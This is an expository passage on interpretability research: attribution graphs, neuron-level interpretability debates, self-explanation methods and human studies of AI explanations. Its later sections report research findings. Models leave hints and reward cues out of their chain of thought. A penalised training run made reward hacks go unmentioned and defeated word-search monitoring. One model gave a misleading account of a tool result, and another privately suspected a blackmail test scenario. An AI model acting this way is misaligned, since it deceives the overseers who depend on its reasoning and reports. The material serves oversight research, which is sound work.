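To build one, the researchers first replace the neurons in the feed-forward sublayers with a transcoder. This is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts a sublayer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the same activations. They then run the prompt and record which earlier tokens the attention sublayers drew on. With those choices held fixed, the contributions to each feature simply add up, as in a linear model. The contribution of feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

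$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$ on this prompt and $w_{s\to t}$ is the combined weight of all the connections from $s$ to $t$. If a feature for Texas has a strength of 4 and the connection has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2. Finally the researchers delete weak links, group similar features, and test the diagram by changing features in the original model.

In one prompt, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A more direct link from Dallas to Austin also contributed. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model worked out the state as a step toward the answer.

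Lindsey and colleagues found that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model does. Someone who wants a reason for a particular medical or financial decision needs an explanation for the prompt that produced it, and the graphs may not provide one.

The gaps arise partly because the transcoder reproduces the sublayers imperfectly. In a smaller test model, the version with a transcoder predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. The graph makes up the difference with "error nodes", which affect the answer but which no one can interpret. The method also takes as given which earlier tokens the attention sublayers draw on, so it cannot explain why the model used one token and not another. Even for a prompt of a few dozen words, reading a graph took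 the researchers hours.

### The move to practical tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had doubts about sparse autoencoders by March 2025. It had tried using them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, but a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations did better, especially on kinds of prompt that had not appeared in training. That December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". It now chooses specific problems in making advanced AI safe that suit its skills, and measures progress by experiment.

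This shift makes sense given how sparse autoencoders are trained. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction and few active features, and a researcher can improve both without learning anything useful about the model. Detecting harmful prompts has a right answer, so researchers can quickly tell whether a method works. But a classifier can detect harmful prompts without revealing why the model responds to them as it does, so a team that solves only such tasks may still be unable to explain the model's decisions.

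Results on practical tasks are also disputed. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models (changing their behaviour by altering how they run), even simple methods outperformed sparse autoencoders. A later paper argued in response that sparse autoencoders can win. Chris Potts, a linguist at Stanford University and adviser to some of the AxBench researchers, records the argument in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026). Potts wrote a rap verse defending the researchers and attacking sparse autoencoders, then a second verse attacking the researchers' side.

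### Cammarata's case against superposition

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers who had made the cat-and-car neuron famous, said that they had misread it. Cammarata, who had moved from OpenAI to the AI start-up Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that superposition was the wrong diagnosis for InceptionV1, and that researchers can study neurons directly without first splitting them up. He calls the essay informal and its main claim a working hypothesis.

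Gao Yunyi (2026), in the Chinese article *推翻一切！*, attributes part of the trouble to the method of generating images, because the software took shortcuts to raise a neuron's activation. ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in the images whether or not the neuron detected those features. Cammarata's team generated images that activated the network more like real photographs do, and also examined what lowered each neuron's activation.

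Researchers used these tools to find that neuron 55 detects V shapes. A fox's pointed face, flames, and the V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat all activate it, while round things such as balls and wheels lower its activation. The label "V shapes" is better than "cats and cars" because it correctly predicts how the neuron responds to things that are neither cats nor cars.

The supposed dog neurons have a similar explanation. Gao reports that they detect objects that face the camera and have two matching sides, as dogs do in many photographs and cars do in some. When the team traced and cut connections, they found that the "car" signal passed through these neurons and then split off into circuits for cars. If this were superposition, a later neuron would have to recover the car from the particular combination of dog neurons. Cammarata says that no neuron does this and he knows of no other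 published circuit with the required structure.

### A cleaner InceptionV1

The other cause was InceptionV1's design. Researchers originally found almost no readable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network, keeping its size and training data the same but adding architectural changes that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, he finds 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret.

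He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. If superposition were a response to a shortage of neurons, neurons in the smaller networks should mix more unrelated things. Instead, they covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a large one has separate neurons for many specific kinds. This is valuable evidence because the two theories predict different results.

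The figure of 99 to 100% applies to the improved design. The original design still produces messy deep layers when Cammarata retrains it, although he says that even its least readable neurons have spread only to neighbouring concepts. The claim that newer designs are much more readable also fits poorly with experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues, who found that none of eight newer networks was easier for people to understand than GoogLeNet. Their participants simply chose between two photographs, and the units tested came from throughout each network, so the two results may not conflict, but the difference between them shows how much a readability figure depends on the test.

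### Recursive generalization

Neurons in language models had seemed even harder to interpret than those in InceptionV1. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a small model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not think of any hypothesis about it. The same year, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

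His new estimates are for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. Its neurons can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole" because the two can respond to different things. In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% had two related jobs, and about 2 to 4% were not yet understood.

Cammarata thinks that most of the mixtures that still look unrelated come from what he calls recursive generalization. As training continues, a neuron's role spreads from one thing to something related, then to something related to that. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A person who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic. Under superposition there would be no such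 path, because the network could have paired "iy" with anything.

People are good at inventing paths, though. Gao gives the example of a neuron that starts by responding to rapeseed flowers, spreads to yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and ends up responding to broccoli. Rapeseed and broccoli also belong to the same plant genus, so a botanist could tell a different, equally convincing story. To find out which story is true, researchers have to check what the neuron responded to at each stage of training. Cammarata says he has done this and the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

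### How much the 90% depends on thresholds

Cammarata warns against taking the percentages too literally. They depend on the layer, on what counts as one job, and especially on how strong an activation must be to count. A neuron that responds strongly to Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Raising the activation threshold can therefore change the number of jobs counted for each of these neurons from several to one.

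Errors in the software can also lower the count. Some of the Titanic neuron's activations seemed unrelated, but they occurred just before the word "boat", and the tool analyzed only the preceding text. Cammarata studied some samples more closely and, counting only strong activations, puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures nearer to 97%, though he notes that the samples were small.

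Focusing on strong activations can make any neuron look simpler than it is, as it did in Zimmermann and colleagues' test. How much this matters depends on how much the network relies on weak activations.

### What the critics say

The essay drew a great deal of attention. *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that one researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history. Potts thought it was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

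Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose role a person can describe, whereas Hilton means how the whole model works, including how those neurons combine. Someone could identify every part of a radio and still be unable to explain why it hums. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata concedes that some readers have taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

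Potts's complaint about evidence was fair in October, when the claims about language models rested on preliminary audits. Several groups have since published measurements, so the complaint is less fair now.

Superposition may also survive in the residual stream, the list of activations that the skip connections carry from block to block. Linsefors (2026) expects to find it there, in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. Every sublayer has to share that list, so there is much more pressure to pack information tightly, and superposition in the neurons as well would create too much interference. If Linsefors is right, Cammarata can be correct about the neurons, but researchers who want to follow a signal from one neuron to another will still have to trace it through superposition in the residual stream.

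### What later measurements found

In November, Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire published a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides the neurons of each feed-forward sublayer into groups called experts and uses only a few experts for each token. When the team switched off the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. This supports Cammarata's emphasis on strong activations.

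The team then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in several ways:

- Another model used them to judge whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- It also used them to predict a neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting those predictions for a neuron that the team had switched off repaired 73% of the damage, measured against the most that could be repaired.
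- Agents wrote new texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last test is impressive because the descriptions had to work beyond the examples they came from. But 95% is easier to achieve than it sounds, because a random passage is unlikely to mention Colorado, Denver or the Rocky Mountains. A rough description such as "Colorado" would do well even if the neuron responded only to Denver. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

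inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first experiment on 23 open-weight models. Goodfire had left one expert untouched because the model uses it for every token. With those neurons included, the share that the model keeps under Goodfire's rule rises from about 8% to 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the model had already sorted the tokens before they reached an expert. The study had not yet checked whether this also applies to the model that Goodfire tested, or whether 90% of neuron poles really have one main job.

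*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also supports returning to neurons. It reports that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model matched its verbs to their subjects. On questions like the one about Dallas, small groups of neurons represented the intermediate step from city to state, and changing them changed the answer. These results suggest researchers can trace some answers without the errors a substitute model introduces.

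In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's contribution also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which should make signals easier to follow through the residual stream. The researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

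### From labels to an explanation

Suppose that Cammarata is right and that researchers eventually label every neuron in every network correctly. The two loan models from earlier show why they still might not be able to explain a decision. Each could be a tiny network in which one neuron detects a steady job, a second detects bills paid on time, and a third adds up the first two and approves the loan if the total, including its bias, is above zero. The strict and lenient models differ only in that bias:

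| | Strict model | Lenient model |
|---|---|---|
| Label of neuron 1 | Steady job | Steady job |
| Label of neuron 2 | Pays bills on time | Pays bills on time |
| Label of neuron 3 | Approve the loan | Approve the loan |
| Bias of neuron 3 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Total for this applicant | 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Total if she loses her job | 0 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 0 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

All three labels are correct and identical in both models, and all three neurons are active in both. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the labels that the applicant would lose her loan in one model, but not in the other, if she lost her job. That information is in the weights and biases, and the researcher has to work out what they do together, which takes a few seconds with three neurons.

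It takes much longer in a language model. The study by inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a model needs for each token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. The last column shows how long a person would take just to read the labels for one token, at one label per second.

| Model family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Reading time for the largest |
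|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 and 286,000 | 79 hours |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 and 187,000 | 52 hours |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 and 105,000 | 29 hours |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 and 170,000 | 47 hours |

Most of these neurons probably have little to do with any particular question about the output. The circuit of 100 neurons for matching verbs shows that a narrow question can have a fairly short answer. But someone has to decide which neurons belong to that answer. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* that researchers still lack a clear idea of what a computation inside a network is, which makes it hard to say where one circuit ends and another begins.

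Even a small share of unreadable neurons can matter. If researchers don't understand 3% of neurons, the chance that they understand every neuron in a circuit of 100 drawn at random is $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%. An explanation can still be accurate if the missing neuron contributes little, but it may not be if that neuron determines how the others combine, as the bias does in the loan models.

Neuron labels also leave out the attention sublayers. Suppose a language model processes a loan application that mentions the applicant's salary and her husband's, and a neuron labelled "high income" becomes active. The model may be using her salary or his as her income, depending on which earlier tokens the attention sublayers drew on. The label fits both cases, so the bank could give her a wrong explanation even when the label is correct.

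A label can also describe what activates a neuron but not how the neuron affects the output. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the model more likely to write "John", both when the answer is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron is active does not mention the name, so someone who relied on it would miss the neuron's contribution to both answers.

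testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, proposes a simple test of whether labels explain anything, which is whether they predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. If a user asks about Colorado, it is no surprise that a Colorado neuron is active. The test is most useful on unfamiliar inputs, such as nonsense text, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. Those are also the cases where an explanation would be most valuable, because people have the least idea of what the model will do.

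Neurons have proved useful for some narrower jobs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into a model. The auditor could compare each neuron with the same neuron in the original model, so the task was specifically to find what the extra training had changed.

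## Can a network explain itself in words?

Researchers need hours to trace a single answer through a language model's circuits, but the model will write an explanation of any answer within seconds if a user asks. The explanation is usually easy to follow. But the model writes it by predicting one token after another, as it writes everything else, and this doesn't guarantee that the explanation matches the computation behind the answer.

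### How a model says it adds

Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the answer about Dallas, also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The attribution graph showed two groups of features working in parallel. One estimated the total at about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. The model answered 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

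The researchers then prompted the model to explain how it had got 95. Its answer described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. Schools teach this method, and the model's training text contains many descriptions of it. The explanation is plausible and leads to the right total, but it is unfaithful, because the graph showed that the model had used a different method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, and learned to add through a separate process.

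### People misreport their reasons too

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people had been wrong about why they did something. In one, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

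In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then answered questions such as which detergent came to mind. The word pairs doubled the share who gave a related answer, in this case the brand Tide, from 10% to 20%. Students tended to explain that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot observe the causes of their own behaviour, so they name whatever would plausibly have caused it. These explanations are right when the real cause is obvious. The model's account of carrying the 1 fits this description well, so people and language models can both give unfaithful explanations. But to find out what had influenced the shoppers, a psychologist would move the stockings around instead of relying on what the shoppers said, and a model's explanation needs the same kind of test.

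### Planting a hint

Researchers run a close equivalent of the detergent experiment on language models. They plant something that changes the model's answer and check whether the model mentions it, usually in its chain of thought, the text it writes as its reasoning before it answers. This text is more plausibly faithful than an explanation given afterwards, because the model can use it to work out the answer.

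In 2025 Yanda Chen and other researchers at Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. They looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, almost certainly because of the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Brevity alone doesn't explain Claude's omissions, because its chains of thought were longer on average when it left the hint out.

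Those models are now nearly two years old, but newer ones can also leave out what influenced them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added to its instructions a line of code that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. However, the effect depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

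### When training punishes the written reasoning

If a model's chain of thought shows that it is cheating, a developer may be tempted to penalise that reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly.

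According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty could no longer reach the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

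Anyone monitoring this model by searching its reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. Its reasoning still discussed nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end, so it was still of some use, but it had become less reliable in the cases a developer would most want to catch.

Training can cause a model's written reasoning to stop matching its behaviour, even without a penalty for mentioning hacks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training open models with a common safeguard, a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's outputs. The models learned to hack while their chains of thought described solving the problem honestly. This may have happened because honest-sounding reasoning was closer to what the original model would have written.

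Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the benchmark for it did not yet exist.

### Finding the words a model is ready to say

The addition case and the hint experiments show that a model's explanation can be wrong, but not whether the model can report any of its internal reasoning. Anthropic's researchers studied this question in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). They searched a model's activations for patterns that make the model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later in the text.

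Their method starts from gradients. Take the list of activations in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. A small change to it will also change the final layer's activations, at that token and at later ones. The Jacobian is a table of gradients that records how strongly each number in the first list affects each number in the second. The researchers averaged this table over many pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts:

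$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial y_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the first list, and $y_{t'}$ is the final layer's list for token $t'$, which is either $t$ or a later token. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average.

Averaging across prompts separates a general readiness to output a word from an effect specific to one prompt. Suppose raising one activation increases the score for "spider" by 2 in every prompt, while raising another increases it by 4 in half the prompts and lowers it by 4 in the rest. The second looks more important in some prompts, but its average effect is zero, so only the first counts as a sign that the model is ready to output "spider".

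To read a layer, the researchers apply the averaged table to its activations and then use the model's own last step, which turns activations into a score for every token:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The matrix $W_U$ holds the weights of that last step, "norm" rescales the activations, and "softmax" turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The result is a ranked list of words. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens. The J-space is their name for the part of the activations that a small number of these word patterns can describe.

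### From spider to ant

The researchers first tested whether the model's reports come from the J-space. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high on the list just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the answer changed to "Rugby".

That is not surprising, since the method is designed to find patterns that lead to words. In a stricter test, the researchers used another method to find the model's full pattern for a concept, then split it in two. The part inside the J-space made up only 6 to 7% of the pattern. Swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the much larger remainder at the same strength. Even that 5% effect disappeared when they kept the concept from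 re-entering the J-space in later layers.

They then tested whether the model also reasons with these patterns. To complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens found "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers exchanged it for "ant" using

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

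where the two columns of $V$ are the patterns for "spider" and "ant", $c$ lists how much of each the activations contain, and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. If $h$ contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the patched version contains 0.5 and 3, and everything else stays the same. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

On 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals worked at earlier layers than swapping the numbers, as one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has. This would be harder to explain if the swap worked only because the pattern for "ant" contains some of the pattern for "6".

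These results are the best evidence so far that a model's account of its own reasoning can be true. If Sonnet 4.5 says it thought of a spider and then recalled how many legs spiders have, it is describing a step that its answer depended on.

### What survives without the J-space

According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, the J-space can hold a few dozen concepts at once and makes up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. To see what the rest of that activity can do alone, the researchers removed the ten strongest word patterns at every token, across a range of layers. They kept the patterns for words the model was about to say so it could still write.

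| Little affected | Fell below the level of the intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Questions that need two steps of reasoning |
| Finding an answer in a given passage | Trivia questions |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Summaries |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable English | Translation |
| Picking the odd one out | Analogies, simple ciphers and sonnets |

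The most extensive removal reduced accuracy on the two-step questions to nearly zero. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the written steps replaced computation otherwise done in the J-space. A chain of thought can therefore be part of the computation and not just a description of it, though the hint experiments show that it may still leave something out.

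The removal also made the models' answers flat and mechanical, though still fluent, when researchers asked them to narrate their stream of consciousness. It had the same effect when the models described an imagined person waiting by the phone for bad news. The J-space therefore seems to support vivid language about anyone's experience, so such language is weak evidence that a model is observing an experience of its own.

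### Reasons the model has no words for

In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model used the passage's language in every task, but only naming the language and the author depended on the word for it in the J-space.

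In a test on line lengths, a model continued a text with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared there and the model answered 46. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed that answer to 65, but had no effect on where the model broke its lines.

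Suppose a user asked this model why it had started a new line, and it replied that the previous line had reached 46 characters. The number might be correct, but the model would have put it into words only to answer the question. The decision itself would have used the same information in another form. Something similar could explain the sum. The lens can show a model reaching 21 and then 42 while solving (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, so the model could report those steps truthfully. But how it adds 4 and 17 may never become available as words, and then it can only repeat what people say about addition.

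A language model may thus report part of its reasoning correctly but be unable to report the rest. For example, a bank's model might lower a loan applicant's score because of both her debts and the clumsy English in her application, but correctly report only the debts because the effect of her English never entered the J-space. If she asked about her English, the model could probably describe it, but its answer would not show whether it had affected the decision.

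The explanation probably leaves out less that matters than readers might infer from "less than a tenth". Much of the activity outside the J-space seems to involve grammar and other low-level processing, which few people would want in an explanation.

A model can also leave out things it has words for. In one experiment, researchers wrote the start of the model's answer so that it chose an option the model normally rejects. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the J-space, yet the model did not object, and in 88% of cases it argued for the option. A reader would have seen only a fluent argument, with no sign that the researchers had made the choice.

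### How far to trust the lens

The lens can show only concepts that fit into a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two words. It also doesn't show how the words it lists are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from the thought that spiders have eight legs or from a doubt about whether they do. The researchers can't make sense of some lists, and nearly all the lists from the first third of the layers are noise, either because there is nothing to find or because the method fails there.

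The most serious limit on self-report is that nobody can yet predict which tasks will use the J-space. The researchers warn that a harmful behaviour might become so well practised that it bypasses the J-space. If so, neither the lens nor the model's own explanation would reveal it.

Anthropic ran these experiments on its own closed models. It has invited commentary from experts in neuroscience, philosophy and interpretability, and released code that outsiders can run on open models. The paper cites earlier work by Li and colleagues, who used a simpler lens to find the unspoken middle step of two-step questions and changed the answer by altering that step. Their work supports the spider result, but not the broader claim that most reportable reasoning happens in the J-space.

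### Turning activations into text

A list of single words is a crude explanation. In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced a method that describes activations in full sentences. It works like a sparse autoencoder, but with text in the middle in place of a list of features. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, receives the activations for one token and writes a description. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training adjusts both to reduce the average error

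$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

where $h$ is the original list of activations, $z$ is the description, and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt. By the end of training, the squared error was 20 to 40% of what someone would get by always guessing the average activations.

This creates a pressure toward accuracy that ordinary explanations lack, because a description that misses what the activations contain will usually lead to a worse reconstruction. But the training does not directly reward true or even readable statements, so the two copies could have developed a private code. To keep the text readable, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries. When they later reworded the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, the reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information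 was in the plain meaning of the text.

### Checking the descriptions

Nobody has a correct description of an activation to compare with, so the team tested the descriptions indirectly. In one test, they edited a description and checked whether the model's behaviour changed to match. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The team changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house", though some of these lines were garbled. In the odd-number experiment, changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model much more likely to give an odd number, as the user had asked.

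In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a calculation tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different number. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that result. A separate attribution graph supported this account. The model's reply gave the user a false idea of where the answer had come from.

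The team also used the method to look for unspoken suspicions that a conversation was a test. In one scenario, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to replace it. It declined without mentioning a test in its written reasoning, but one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In ten of 16 sets of test conversations, the descriptions revealed such suspicions in more than 5% of conversations. In seven of those ten sets, the model never voiced any.

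The researchers could not directly check whether the model suspected a test, so they made changes that should raise or lower its suspicion. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic generally reduced mentions of a test in the descriptions, and adding activations associated with being tested increased them. This supports using the method to compare situations, but if 20% of descriptions mention a test, that does not mean the model suspected one exactly 20% of the time.

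Individual statements in the descriptions are much less reliable. Many were false statements about the text that the model was reading, and this didn't improve with training. For a passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty, a description might get the subject right but name a source that the passage never mentioned. Statements were true more often when they were about general themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred over several tokens. The researchers could find these errors by looking at the text, but they have no similar way to check statements about the model's reasoning.

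The verbalizer is itself a large model, so it may add its own guesses to what the activations contain. It may also fail to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which other methods may detect even though the model cannot describe it. Each description also covers only a single moment, so it can suggest that the model has computed the answer 491, but it does not explain how the model added the numbers.

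## Do explanations help people predict the AI or catch its mistakes?

An accurate description of what a network computed may still not help the person reading it. Researchers test whether explanations help by showing some participants an AI's output with an explanation and others only the output.

These experiments measure at least four things. Suppose an AI diagnoses a patient with pneumonia and shows the doctor a heat map of the chest X-ray. The heat map may make her feel that she understands the AI, help her predict its diagnosis of the next patient, help her diagnose more patients correctly, or help her notice when the AI is wrong. Any one of these can happen without the others. If the AI is usually right, a doctor who always agrees with it will usually diagnose correctly but never catch a mistake. Another doctor may correctly predict that the AI will diagnose pneumonia in every patient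 over 80 without realising that this is a fault.

### Predicting a simple model

People can learn to predict a model's output if the model is simple enough. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 paid online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants could see the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only the predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

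In two of the experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction before seeing it. Those who saw the two-feature model's weights were clearly the most accurate. Those who saw all eight weights of the larger model were the least accurate, even compared with people who saw no weights.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model followed it no more closely than others followed the eight-feature model with hidden weights. Following it more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments. The weights were a complete and faithful explanation, which no post-hoc method can guarantee for a deep network, so unfaithfulness cannot be why seeing them didn't improve people's decisions.

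### Missing a mistake in plain sight

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. Participants who could see the model's weights could have worked out why, but they corrected the price less than participants who couldn't. The effect appeared in three of the four experiments, but it was small. Judging by the reported statistics, seeing the weights explains about 1 to 3% of the variation in how far people departed from the model's price.

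Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the odd apartment. In support of this, the disadvantage disappeared when participants estimated every price themselves before seeing the model, and essentially disappeared when a red message told them that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual.

The researchers had used the same weights to design the trap, because the weights showed that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. The weights therefore helped people looking for a fault but distracted people estimating a price.

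Similar mistakes in a hospital could harm patients. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians in 13 US states to read descriptions of patients with respiratory failure and judge the cause. For some patients, the clinicians had help from a reasonably accurate AI model, and for others, from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. The biased model's heat maps highlighted irrelevant things, such as low bone density in the oldest patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

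Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps. The heat maps therefore reduced the loss by about 2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with a true benefit of up to 7 points, but even that would probably leave clinicians less accurate than with no AI.

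A heat map over the bones does not show that the model is relying on age. To catch the bias, a clinician has to notice that the bones are irrelevant to pneumonia, guess that the model is using them to estimate the patient's age, and then discount its advice.

### Deciding with the AI's help

Many early studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out that in the studies they reviewed, the AI alone did better than people working with it. In one study, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with an AI's help and explanations, but the AI alone reached 87%.

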